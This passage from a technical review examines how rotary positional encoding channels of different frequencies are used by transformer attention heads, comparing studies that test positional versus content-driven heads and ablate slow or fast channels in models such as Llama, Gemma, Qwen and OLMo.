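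Averaging over heads may cause some of this disagreement. If half the heads have a fast dominant channel and half have a slow one, the average falls between them, possibly where no head has a band. Reporting the distribution over heads would show whether the rule is wrong or the average is misleading.

### Fast channels in long-distance retrieval

Chiang and Yogatama give a simpler reason for neglecting fast channels. To retrieve a fact that could be anywhere in a long text, a head's query must match the right key at any distance. If all distances from 0 to 2,047 tokens are equally likely, a channel with a frequency of 0.001 contributes at most 83% of |q| |k| on average, whatever the angle between query and key. The limit falls to 7% at a frequency of 0.01 and below 0.1% at a frequency of 1. Fast channels therefore add noise to the score without helping to identify the key.

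One experiment used a single attention head with 128 dimensions. The head had to learn 1,000 queries, each with its own key and value. In each trial, it received a random 128 of the key-value pairs and had to return the value for a given query. One version applied RoPE to the keys, with positions up to 2,048, and the other used no RoPE.

With RoPE, the learned queries and keys had smaller entries in the fast dimensions. Removing those dimensions hardly affected the loss, while removing the slow ones raised it sharply. Neither pattern appeared without RoPE. Since the task was otherwise the same, this is good evidence that RoPE caused the head to use the fast dimensions less. But knowing position did not help with this task, so the result does not show that fast dimensions are useless in general.

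Chiang and Yogatama then examined instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In all three, the row sums of the query matrix increased towards the slow channels. To measure use on actual text, they trained a mask for each head that multiplied each query dimension by a number between 0 and 1. Training penalized both large mask values and changes to the head's output. The slow dimensions again had higher average values. Removing every dimension with a value below 0.5 changed accuracy on a question-answering test by less than 1.5 points in each model.

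Such a mask shows which dimensions affect a head's output, not which ones help the model answer correctly. Its penalty is also the same size for every head, so a head with small outputs could lose useful dimensions because removing them changes its output only slightly. Chiang and Yogatama acknowledge the first problem and therefore also tested the effect of removing dimensions directly. They limited this test to heads that gave a lot of weight to the supplied documents while the model processed the question and generated the answer. They call these retrieval heads, although a head can meet this criterion without attending to the needed fact.

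Each of the 2,655 questions came with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The table gives the percentage answered correctly, averaged over tests with the answer in the first, tenth and last document. The paper numbers the dimensions in order of frequency, so removing 16 of them removes eight whole channels.

| Channels removed from retrieval heads | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
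| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 8 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 16 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 8 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 16 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

Removing the fastest quarter of the channels lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points, while removing the slowest eighth lowered it by between 10 and 39. In Llama, removing the eight slowest channels cut accuracy from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but did not reduce it when the answer was in the last document, closest to the question. OLMo showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In Qwen, accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was. The test left out the middle 32 channels, so the point at which channels become useful is unknown from these results.

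### Is low use an effect of the design?

The uneven usage appears only with training, so it is not built in. But the controlled experiment shows that the encoding can make some channels unhelpful for a task, and training then reduces their use. RoPE also gives every head in a layer the same full list of frequencies. A head that retrieves distant facts has little use for the fast channels, and a previous-token head has little use for the slow ones, so each will leave part of the list nearly unused. Other heads may still need the frequencies that one head barely uses.

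Results also depend on whether an experiment removes a channel or only stops its rotation, because a channel without rotation still compares queries with keys. Oka, Saito and colleagues stopped the rotation in the slowest quarter of Llama 3's channels, and perplexity stayed at 2.29. They conclude that the model makes little use of these channels, but the result shows only that the model did not need their rotation to predict text of that length. Chiang and Yogatama removed half as many slow channels entirely from the retrieval heads of the closely related Llama 3.1, and accuracy halved. Phi-3 does need the rotation in its slow channels, since stopping it in the slowest tenth raised perplexity from 2.8 to 46.

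Wu and colleagues' rule does not easily explain why Llama 3.1 depends on its eight slowest channels. At Llama 3.1's slowed frequencies, even the fastest of these eight has an unambiguous range of about 2.4 million tokens, roughly 19 times the model's 128,000-token context. Faster channels could cover every distance in that context and separate positions better. Over a few thousand tokens of documents, the eight channels turn by at most a few thousandths of a radian, so distance barely changes their contribution to the attention score. That stability more likely explains their importance for retrieval than any information they carry about position.

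## Deciding whether a head attends by position or by content

Frequency usage shows which channels a head relies on, but not whether it attends by position or by content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) proposes a test that works with any encoding. The test swaps the contents of two keys and recomputes the scores. The head is positional if the scores stay at the same positions, and content-driven, or "symbolic" in the paper's terms, if they move with the tokens.

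To state this exactly, fix a query and write s(k, j) for the score it gives to key content k at position j. On a given text, the head is

- *positional* if s(k, j) = s(k′, j) for all contents k and k′ and every position j before the query;
- *content-driven* if s(k, j) = s(k, j′) for every content k and all positions j and j′ before the query.

Suppose a query gives "cat" at position 3 a score of 5 nats and "dog" at position 8 a score of 1 nat. If the two words swap places, a head that attends by position gives 5 nats to "dog", now at position 3, while a head that attends by content still gives 5 nats to "cat", now at position 8.

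A NoPE head is content-driven on every text, because the key's position j does not enter its score. A RoPE head is positional whenever all its keys are the same vector. An ALiBi head is never strictly content-driven, since moving a key changes its penalty, but the heads with the smallest slopes can come close.

The label "positional" or "content-based" describes how a head behaves on a particular text, and many heads fit neither definition. For example, Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends to a certain token in a certain position, so its attention depends on both position and content.

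### Why a focused head cannot be both

Suppose one key has content k at position j and another has content k′ at position j′. If the head is positional, replacing k with k′ at position j doesn't change the score, so s(k, j) = s(k′, j). If the head is also content-driven, moving k′ to position j′ doesn't change it either, so s(k′, j) = s(k′, j′). The two original scores are therefore equal. This holds for every pair of keys, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens.

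Urrutia and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Let P be the mean squared change in score when a random permutation puts other contents at each place, and let C be the mean squared change when it moves each content to another place. Then

variance of the original scores ≤ P + C.

The proof follows the same two steps. The variance is half the mean squared difference between two scores picked at random, and using s(k′, j) as an intermediate score splits each difference into one change of each kind. If both kinds of change are typically 0.1 nats, the standard deviation of the scores is at most 0.14 nats.

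In a long text, a small variance in scores does not guarantee even attention. If a head scores one of 10,000 keys 10 nats above all the others, the standard deviation is only 0.1 nats, yet that key receives 69% of the attention. An average over all permutations hides this peak because most swaps do not involve that key. A practical measure has to emphasise the swaps that move a lot of attention.

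### Swapping lines in a prompt

Urrutia and colleagues use scores that separate attention by position from attention by content in real models. Their prompts list 256 facts such as "Alice likes the color Red", one per line, and then ask for one person's colour. Treating each line as a block, the researchers chose nine evenly spaced blocks, swapped pairs of them, and recorded the average attention weight from the prompt's last token to each block.

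Suppose two blocks swap places, and the head's average attention weights on the first and second places are (a, b) before the swap and (a′, b′) after it. The positional score is the cosine similarity between (a′, b′) and (a, b), and the content score is the cosine similarity between (a′, b′) and (b, a). Each final score is an average over swaps that counts a swap more when a and b differ more.

A score near 1 can mislead when a head is only mildly focused, because the other score may also be high. If a perfectly positional head gives one block twice the weight of the other, its positional score is 1, but its content score is still 0.8. At a ratio of ten to one, the content score drops to 0.2, so the two scores separate sharply focused heads well. The experiment also differs from the definitions in that it moves text rather than key vectors. In later layers, a line may produce different keys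 in its new place because it follows different text.

Urrutia and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen2 0.5B and 1.5B. In Gemma, heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers content-driven. Content-driven behaviour dominated when the answer to the question was in the first line, and positional behaviour gradually came to dominate as the answer moved towards the last line.

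The researchers then treated each rotary channel as a small head with its own softmax and scored it in the same way. Slow channels attended mostly by content, and moderately fast ones mostly by position. The fastest channels often scored high on both measures, which indicates nearly even attention. One head in the middle of Gemma also scored high on both measures overall, but because it combined the two kinds of channel. Most of its key norm was in slow, content-driven channels, but a range of intermediate, positional channels also contributed.

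The result for the fastest channels partly reflects block size. A line such as "Alice likes the color Red" has about six tokens, and a channel with a frequency of 1 completes a turn in 6.3 tokens. The channel's peaks and troughs nearly cancel within each line, so every line gets about the same average weight. The test also measures attention only from the end of the prompt to the listed facts, so it would not detect a head that attends to the token just before the query. The result therefore does not rule out a positional role for fast channels at short range.

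### Controlling accuracy through the frequency

Urrutia and colleagues trained models with one layer, one head and one rotary channel to test whether a head needs particular frequencies. In the *index task*, the last token is a number, and the model must return the symbol at that position. In the *retrieval task*, the text pairs symbols with numbers, the last token is a symbol, and the model must return the number paired with it. Each text had 32 tokens plus this final query token.

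A content-driven head cannot solve the index task, because its output stays the same when the earlier tokens change places. A positional head fails at retrieval when the answer moves, since it keeps attending to the old position.

Separate models were trained at ten frequencies, from zero to about 0.19 radians per token, which is one full turn over the text. Models with very low frequencies failed the index task, and models with higher ones failed retrieval. Because only the frequency differed between models, this is stronger evidence than the correlations in pretrained models. But "high" here is relative to the length of the text. A channel with a frequency of 1 radian per token would turn about five times in 33 tokens, and a single channel that turns more than once gives the index head several equal peaks.

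On the index task, models with too low a frequency did worst when the answer was in the middle, so accuracy plotted against position was U-shaped. A slow channel gives neighbouring positions similar scores, so a token in the middle competes with close neighbours on both sides, while a token at either end has them on only one side. If the channel makes half a turn over 32 tokens and the score is the cosine of the angle, the correct token receives about 6.5% of the attention weight at either end and 4.3% in the middle.

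Retrieval with too high a frequency gave an inverted U because the query can correct for the rotation at only one distance, and the best compromise is the middle of the text. In a simplified version that Urrutia and colleagues analyse, the channel again makes half a turn. At a fraction t of the way through the text, the correct token scores sin(πt) and a wrong one scores −sin(πt), so the contrast is greatest in the middle and disappears at the ends. With 31 earlier tokens, the correct one receives about 14% of the weight in the middle and 6.5% at either end. The U-shaped curve resembles the known tendency of language models to miss facts in the middle of long documents, but the proofs cover only the attention weights of a single head.

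A third task required both abilities. The symbol appeared twice, and the model had to return the partner of its latest occurrence. Models with a single frequency could not solve it, but models with two channels could if one had a frequency of zero and the other turned slowly enough. The zero-frequency channel matches the symbol, and the slow channel adds cos(ωr), a small recency bonus that decides between the matches. The bonus must be too small to raise a wrong symbol's score above a correct one's. For 32 tokens and 16 symbols, the paper's construction requires ω to be below about 0.012.

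### A previous-token head built by hand

A head that must find the previous token in a text of thousands of tokens needs more than one channel. If a single channel has a frequency of 1 radian per token, and the angle between query and key is set so that the score peaks at distance 1, then the score at distance r is cos(r − 1) times the peak. The channel makes nearly a full turn in six tokens, so the score is back to 0.96 of the peak at distance 7, and it reaches 0.9998 of the peak at distance 45.

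No other frequency avoids the problem. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the permutation test, shows that with one channel and vectors of length one, the highest-scoring wrong position in a text of n tokens can come within 2π²/n² of the peak. For 100 tokens, that is 0.002 nats.

Adding channels removes the false peaks, because channels with different frequencies peak again at different distances. In a 128-dimensional head with a base of 10,000, the next two frequencies are 0.866 and 0.750. At distance 7, these channels contribute 0.46 and −0.21, which lowers the mean of the three to 0.40. The table gives the mean over the fastest one, three and eight channels when all of them peak at distance 1.

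| Distance | One channel | Three channels | Eight channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.40 | −0.36 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.18 |
| 51 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

Three channels still leave strong false peaks at distances 8 and 51, and eight channels remove both. But the slower channels barely rotate from one token to the next, so including them makes distances 0 and 2 harder to tell from distance 1. The fastest channels separate the previous token from its neighbours, and somewhat slower ones separate it from tokens farther back.

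Barbero and colleagues prove that RoPE can make a head that attends to the previous token as sharp as desired for any fixed maximum length. They give every token the same query and the same key, chosen so that the score peaks at distance 1. This construction comes from their proof that a score can peak at any distance. Lengthening the vectors multiplies every gap between scores, so the weight on the previous token approaches 1. A peak at distance 0 gives a *diagonal head*, in which each token attends to itself.

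One channel is enough in theory to make distance 1 score highest, but the query and key vectors would have to be very large. A channel with a frequency of 1 would need a peak score of about 32,000 nats to score distance 45 lower by 5 nats. With eight channels, a peak of about 24 nats puts every other distance in the table at least 5 nats below distance 1.

A NoPE head cannot do the same by itself. If the input is a start marker followed by the same token twice, the two copies have identical keys in the first layer, so the last token must give them equal weight, and neither can receive more than half. A previous-token head would have to put nearly all the weight on the first copy, and a diagonal head would have to put it on the second. The proof does not cover later layers, where earlier heads may already have made the copies different.

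### Positional heads in Gemma's first layer

In the first layer of Gemma 7B, head 5, a diagonal head, and head 8, a previous-token head, rely most on fast channels. Barbero and colleagues checked how closely these heads follow the construction by comparing each score with the limit it would reach if the query and key were perfectly aligned.

For the tokens listed in the paper, head 5's score for the current token is mostly between 70% and 81% of the limit, and its score for the previous token is much lower. Head 8 follows the construction less closely. Its scores for the previous token are only 18 to 45% of the limit, but they are still 10.6 to 30.1 nats above its scores for the current token, so the alignment need not be perfect to produce a clear pattern. The limits vary widely from token to token, which shows that the queries and keys are not identical, whereas in the proof they are.

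Other models show the same link with fast channels. In a Llama model, Li found a correlation of 0.68 between a head's attention to the previous token and how much of the direction-sensitive part of its query-key product lies in fast channels.

### Heads that attend at a fixed lag

Previous-token and diagonal heads are special cases of heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, which appears as a diagonal stripe in the attention grid. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such a head *slash-dominant* at lag Δ if its average weight at distance Δ reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 on texts of 6,000 tokens, they found heads with lags from 0 to 4 in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

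Uniform attention would give an average weight of only about 0.0015 at these lags, so an average of 0.1 shows a strong preference. But a head can qualify while putting 90% of its weight elsewhere. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires nearly every token to put nearly all its weight at the lag.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the texts with random tokens, and the stripes remained. Most heads kept more than half of their original average weight at the lag, and in many heads that weight increased. This is a cruder version of the permutation test because it changes all the contents at once and checks only one distance.

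The reason lies in the queries and keys before rotation. Cheng and colleagues stacked the vectors for all tokens into a matrix and calculated the share of its total squared size that lay along a single direction. In the fixed-lag heads of each model, the average share was above 90% for the queries, the keys or both. A head is positional by Urrutia and colleagues' definition if all its keys are nearly the same vector. A high share for the queries alone is weaker evidence, because the keys can still carry content.

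The queries and keys in these heads vary much less than the token vectors they are computed from, even though the weight matrices have no single dominant direction. In the first layers of Gemma and Llama, the token vectors share a common component, and the queries and keys come mainly from it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the low variation in Qwen2.5 to large learned constants that the model adds to every query and key.

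With the same query and key at every position, each channel contributes a fixed cosine wave, and the stripe appears where the waves add up. To test which channels matter, the researchers divided the 64 channels into fast, middle and slow thirds and stopped the rotation in six channels of one third at a time. The weight at the lag fell most when they stopped fast channels, less for middle ones and least for slow ones. In these heads, a channel that does not rotate adds nearly the same amount to every key's score, so stopping its rotation is almost the same as removing it.

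The middle third of Llama 3's rotary channels take from about 470 to 28,000 tokens to complete a turn. These channels can help separate nearby tokens from those thousands of positions back, as the slower channels did in the hand-built head, but they cannot distinguish a lag of 1 from a lag of 2.

Cheng and colleagues also report lags between 500 and 5,000 tokens, including 804, 937 and 1,934 in Qwen2.5. For these they lowered the threshold to 0.001, only about two to six times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. One first-layer head had several such lags. These faint stripes may be places where the waves happen to add up, and the study does not show that the model uses them to fetch information.

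### Positional heads on longer texts

Because a positional head depends on a precise angle, it may fail on texts longer than those it was trained on. Urrutia and colleagues tested this in a follow-up study, using 12-layer models with one head per layer. In the *number task*, each number specifies how many tokens to go back, and the model must follow up to four jumps to reach a letter. The *letter task* has the same structure, but each jump goes to a matching letter.

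Both models were trained on 17-token texts. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on texts of up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely worked beyond its training length. The extra tokens came before the part of the text containing the answer, so the required jumps did not get longer.

Large commercial models showed a similar gap on single jumps. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 all scored below 10% on the number task at 100 tokens and above 65% on the letter task. This is weak support for the theory, because the researchers could not inspect those models' heads, and counting back 100 tokens may be hard for other reasons.

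### What training has to arrange

Cheng and colleagues call fixed-lag heads an intrinsic effect of the architecture, but they ran their random-token test only on trained models, so it shows only that the pattern does not depend on the prompt. RoPE sets the frequency of each cosine wave. Training has to make the keys alike, set the angles so that the waves line up at a useful lag, and make the vectors long enough in the fast channels for the peak to stand out. For a content-driven head, training instead has to keep the keys distinct and rely on channels that rotate little over the text.

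In the follow-up's training curves, every head started with high scores on both the positional and the content measure, because small random weights produce nearly even attention. By the time accuracy reached its maximum, each head scored high on one measure and low on the other. The letter task produced only content-driven heads. In the number task, positional heads made the jumps and content-driven heads carried the answer through the remaining layers. The positional heads appeared one after another, and the model learned one-jump problems before longer ones.

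Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head from a first layer whose query weights start at zero. Their two-layer model learns from examples in which each answer directly follows its question, so looking one token back is useful. If each answer came Δ tokens after its question, the same argument would give a head with lag Δ, so the data determine the lag here. The proof assumes frequencies whose waves add up to a single sharp peak. It also lets the first layer use only a component that all tokens share, which prevents that layer from learning to match content. The theorem therefore does not explain why a real head would become positional instead.

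RoPE's fixed frequencies also limit what a head can learn. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained a one-head model to report whether a certain token fell within a given interval. With standard RoPE, the head relied mainly on the second-fastest channel and barely used most of the others. When training could also adjust the frequencies, the head used all its dimensions.

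## Testing whether low-frequency channels carry semantic content

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow channels of Gemma 7B carry semantic information, and other researchers now build on the idea. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RoSA*, treat it as established and use it to choose which channels to adjust when they fine-tune a model. The idea combines three claims that need different evidence:

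- *Slow channels can carry content almost undisturbed by distance.* This follows from the frequencies, and we can calculate how far it holds.
- *Trained models match content there.* Only measurements and experiments on trained models can show this.
- *Slow channels carry nothing positional.* This claim is much stronger, because a channel can match content and still favour some distances.

"Semantic" means little more here than content-driven. A channel that recognises apostrophes counts as much as one that recognises topics.

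### How far a match survives

If a query and key are aligned in a channel, the channel's contribution to the score falls with distance r as cos(ωr). It stays above 95% of its starting value until the channel has turned about 0.32 radians, which takes 0.32/ω tokens. In a 128-dimensional head with a base of 10,000, even the slowest channel reaches that point after about 2,750 tokens. With a base of 500,000, the slowest channel takes about 129,000 tokens, and 17 of the 64 channels keep an aligned pair's contribution above 95% of its starting value throughout a 4,096-token text. Slow channels can therefore carry content across a long text in models with a large base, but much less reliably in models with a base of 10,000.

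Barbero and colleagues prove (Theorem 6.1) that, in a long enough text, a head with a single rotating channel cannot put nearly all its weight on a target token wherever that token stands. To receive more than half the weight, the target must have the highest score. A token at distance r has the score |q| |k| cos(ωr − φ), which is positive at some distances and negative at others. In a long enough text, the target can be at a distance where its score is negative while another token is at a distance where its score is positive, so the target gets at most half the weight. A head without positional encoding avoids the problem, because moving a token does not change its score.

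The argument also holds for heads with several channels. Each rotating channel's contribution averages to zero over all distances, so the target's total score must be zero or lower at some distances, and any other token's total score must be zero or higher at some distances.

The theorem gives no minimum text length. For an aligned match, the slowest channel's contribution falls to zero after a quarter turn, which takes about 13,600 tokens with a base of 10,000 and 640,000 with a base of 500,000. *CoPE* (2026) tries to limit the damage by softly clipping the low end of the frequency range. It reports better results than standard RoPE in models trained on 64,000-token texts, both within and beyond that length.

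### The apostrophe head

Barbero and colleagues' most detailed example of semantic attention is Gemma 7B's apostrophe head. It attends to an apostrophe if one comes just before the current token, and otherwise to the start marker. An apostrophe in that position scores about 7 nats and the start marker about 2, so the apostrophe gets roughly 150 times as much weight. All other tokens score between about 0 and −12.

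Barbero and colleagues believe that the head's fast channels recognise an apostrophe in the previous position, while a slow band supplies its default attention to the start marker. If so, the slow band only separates the start marker from everything else, which is a very simple content distinction. Because the start marker always comes first, natural text alone cannot show whether the model recognises the token or its position.

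The slow band is centred on channel 119, which turns by about a quarter of a circle over Gemma's 8,192-token context. A turn that large would reduce the channel's contribution to zero if the query and key started out aligned, although Barbero and colleagues call this relatively stable. The head seems to keep working despite the rotation because training has set the angles between queries and keys favourably. Assuming the vectors stay the same in longer texts, we can use those listed in the paper to calculate the channel's contribution at longer distances.

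| Distance | Start marker (nats) | Ordinary token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.6 | −5.3 |
| 4,000 | 2.1 | −8.8 |
| 8,192 | 1.3 | −6.4 |
| 12,000 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Within the training length, the start marker stays at least 6.6 nats above every ordinary token. At around 12,000 tokens, the most distant ordinary tokens overtake it, which is the kind of failure the theorem predicts. Other channels might delay or hasten this failure in the full head.

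The same numbers are evidence against the claim that slow channels carry no positional information. In this channel, an ordinary token 4,000 tokens back scores 3.5 nats lower than one next to the query, which divides its weight by about 30. This dependence on distance has little effect when the start marker takes most of the attention.

### Training models without slow rotation

If slow channels serve mainly to match content, a model should work without rotating them. Barbero and colleagues tested this with *p-RoPE*, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the channels. They trained Gemma 2B models from scratch on English Wikipedia or on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 512 texts of 8,192 tokens, with a rotary base of 10,000 unless stated otherwise. The table gives perplexity on held-out text.

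| Channels that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All (standard RoPE) | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All, with base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Three quarters, spread over the full range of speeds | 4.4537 | 6.4562 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
| None (NoPE) | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

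Stopping rotation in the slowest quarter of channels lowered perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and by 0.01% on FlanV2. Barbero and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so differences this small could come from the random seed. The control that stopped the fastest quarter instead beat standard RoPE by less than 0.1% on Wikipedia and was 0.4% worse on FlanV2. All three versions with a quarter of the channels unrotated beat standard RoPE on Wikipedia, so having some unrotated channels may matter more there than which channels they are.

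The slowest quarter contains every channel with a frequency of 0.001 or less. Over 8,192 tokens these channels would have turned by between 0.9 and 8 radians, so removing their rotation was not a trivial change. The result shows that a model can learn to predict text about equally well without that rotation. It is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary RoPE model does with its slow channels, because each p-RoPE model learned its own weights. Barbero and colleagues also note that 8,192 tokens is a fairly short context and that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on tasks.

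Most of the benefit of rotation came from the fast channels. Rotating only the fastest quarter of channels achieved 83% of the improvement from NoPE to standard RoPE on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2.

In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka and colleagues instead removed the channels that hardly turn, by lowering the rotary base. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 1,024-token web texts, using a base of either 10,000 or 1,024. With the larger base, the slowest channel turns by 7 degrees over a text, and 11 of the 64 channels turn by less than half a radian (about 29 degrees). With the smaller base, the slowest channel turns by 64 degrees.

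Perplexity at the training length was almost the same, at 19.77 with the larger base and 19.88 with the smaller one. But on the needle test, the model with the smaller base failed when the needle was near the beginning of the text, while the other model found it wherever it was placed. When Oka and colleagues raised the smaller base to 8,192 without retraining, that model retrieved most needles in texts of around 4,096 tokens.

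This is better evidence that long-range retrieval benefits from nearly stationary channels, because training differed only in the base and the test measured retrieval directly. It fits the claim that trained models match content in those channels. But changing the base also changes the speed of the middle channels, so the slow channels may not account for the whole difference.

### Models that leave parts unrotated

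Some developers left parts of their models unrotated before anyone proposed the semantic explanation. Barbero and colleagues cite GPT-NeoX (2022) and DeepSeek-V2 (2024) as models whose developers found partial rotation useful. Llama 4, released in 2025, has whole layers with no positional encoding.

Models leave out some or all of the rotation for different reasons. DeepSeek-V2 keeps part of each head unrotated so that it can store keys in a compressed form, which rotation would complicate. Bayram lists several newer designs, including heads that rotate only some dimensions, mixtures of RoPE and NoPE attention, and models whose positional encoding is removed after training. According to Bayram, these are all meant to address RoPE's limitations over long distances.

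Such models show that a transformer can make good use of unrotated queries and keys, but not that a fully rotated model uses its slow channels in the same way. A layer that is entirely unrotated has no slow or fast channels, so its success is not evidence of how content is divided among frequencies. *LeRoPE* (2026) notes that methods such as p-RoPE fix the allocation by hand before training, and it makes the frequencies learnable instead.

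### Stopping a rotation and removing a channel

Experiments on trained models can stop a slow channel's rotation, which leaves its comparison of queries and keys in place, or set the channel to zero, which removes the comparison as well.

Suppose an aligned query and key contribute 5 nats in a channel that rotates by 0.2 radians over a text. Stopping the rotation changes that contribution by at most 0.1 nats, while zeroing the channel removes all 5. If stopping the rotation has no effect but zeroing the channel does a lot of damage, the channel was important for the content it carried.

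Oka and colleagues stopped the rotation of slow channels in several pretrained models, without retraining them, and measured perplexity on 4,096-token Wikipedia texts. The turn in the table is the largest angle any stopped channel would have rotated through over 4,096 tokens, calculated from the models' frequencies.

| Model | Slowest channels stopped | Largest turn (radians) | Perplexity before / after |
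|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 1.0 | 2.52 / 2.70 |
| Gemma 7B | 25% | 4.1 | 2.52 / 81.66 |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 1.1 | 2.54 / 2.58 |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 4.1 | 2.54 / over 100 |
| Llama 3 | 25% | 0.2 | 2.29 / 2.29 |
| Llama 3 | 50% | 5.8 | 2.29 / 84.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50% | 2.1 | 2.29 / 5.53 |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 0.1 | 6.22 / 6.22 |
| Qwen3 | 50% | 4.1 | 6.22 / 7.46 |
| Phi-3 | 10% | 0.02 | 2.84 / 46.11 |
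| Phi-3 | 25% | 0.1 | 2.84 / 46.36 |

These results do not support Oka and colleagues' conclusion that models make little use of the channels slower than the high-norm band, because channels still match content when their rotation is stopped. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, stopping the slowest quarter also barely changes the calculation, because those channels turn by at most 12 degrees over the whole text. *LeRoPE* concludes more narrowly from the same results that models use the slowest channels only weakly for position.

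Even that conclusion may not hold for longer texts. Over Llama 3.1's full context of 128,000 tokens, some channels in the slowest quarter rotate by about 0.9 radians. Stopping a rotation of similar size raised perplexity by 7% in Gemma and 2% in Llama 2.

The larger interventions count against the claim that slow channels carry no positional information. Gemma and Llama 2 failed when the slowest quarter of channels stopped rotating, so their attention depended on that rotation. The rotation may have provided information about distance, or the queries and keys may only have adapted to it, as they seem to have done in the apostrophe head. Stopping that quarter also reaches the high-norm band in both models.

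Phi-3 does not fit the pattern. Oka and colleagues suggest that it depends on slow rotation because its sparse attention blocks many pairs of tokens. But the first channels whose rotation they stopped normally turn by only about one degree over the text, and stopping more channels made almost no further difference. Removing so little positional information seems unlikely to do so much damage. A mismatch between the modified code and the way Phi-3 stores its channels would more easily explain the damage, although the paper reports no such problem.

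### Zeroing slow channels in retrieval heads

Bayram used the other intervention. In each test, Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in a long text, usually from old books, and asked the model to return it. Bayram first looked for retrieval heads, which are heads whose largest attention weight often fell on the passphrase when the model was about to answer. In OLMo 2 7B, on texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, disabling all 87 retrieval heads lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.00, while disabling 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

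The next experiment kept the 30 highest-scoring heads but zeroed some of the dimensions in all of them at once. Bayram sorted the dimensions by their actual rotary frequency, so 32 dimensions correspond to the 16 slowest of the 64 channels. The table gives recall over 200 prompts of 4,096 tokens each.

| Dimensions zeroed per head, of 128 | Slowest | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
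| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.375 |

The large gap at 32 dimensions shows that the number removed does not explain the loss. But a random choice of 32 includes only about eight of the 32 slowest, and it usually removes only one of a channel's two dimensions. The random control therefore shows that retrieval still works when scattered dimensions are removed, but it doesn't test whether removing an equally large block of middle-frequency channels would hurt retrieval as much.

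Bayram ran more specific controls that zeroed only 16 dimensions. Zeroing the fastest 16 left recall at 1.00, as did zeroing the slowest 16 in other heads from the same layers. Zeroing the 16 dimensions with the largest query weights also had no effect, so large weights did not identify the dimensions necessary for retrieval. Zeroing the slowest 16 in the retrieval heads lowered recall by an average of 0.115 over three sets of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.025, but raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 2.17 to 2.19.

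### Other models and the choice of heads

The effect was much larger in Qwen2.5 7B, where zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in 30 retrieval heads lowered recall to 0.31. It was also less specific, since perplexity on ordinary text rose by 10% and the same change in other heads lowered recall to 0.92. In one run with 8,192-token texts, recall fell to 0.22.

Bayram then compared five models by zeroing the slowest eighth of the dimensions in half of each model's retrieval heads. All five lost recall:

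| Model | Drop in recall | Recall after the same change in other heads |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.125 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.585 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The sizes of the drops are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how many heads the experiment changes. In Qwen2.5 14B, changing 30% of the retrieval heads caused a drop of 0.045, while changing all of them caused a drop of 0.975. Changing too few heads can therefore make slow channels falsely appear unimportant.

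In Mistral, the control did more damage than the intervention. Bayram attributed this to poor identification of the retrieval heads and repeated the test with a stricter definition, based on attention back to the passphrase while the model writes it. With the new heads, the intervention reduced recall to zero, while the control stayed at 1.00. In Qwen2.5 7B, the heads selected by both definitions made up only 14% of the combined set, but zeroing slow dimensions caused a severe loss with either definition. That makes the result less dependent on the definition, though it also suggests that neither captures all the heads involved.

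Bayram acknowledges other limits. All the tests use one artificial task, most use texts of 4,096 tokens, and only OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 7B were tested with three sets of prompts. The models ran in 8-bit precision. But the basic finding agrees with that of Chiang and Yogatama, who removed slow channels from retrieval heads and saw accuracy fall on questions about real documents.

### Position or content?

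The zeroed dimensions are unlikely to carry long-range position, though Bayram interprets them that way. As in Llama 3.1, their frequencies are too low. Over 4,096 tokens, the eight slowest channels in Qwen2.5 turn by at most 1.3 degrees, and the 16 slowest in OLMo 2 by at most 12 degrees. The comparison of queries and keys that zeroing removed from these heads was therefore almost entirely independent of distance.

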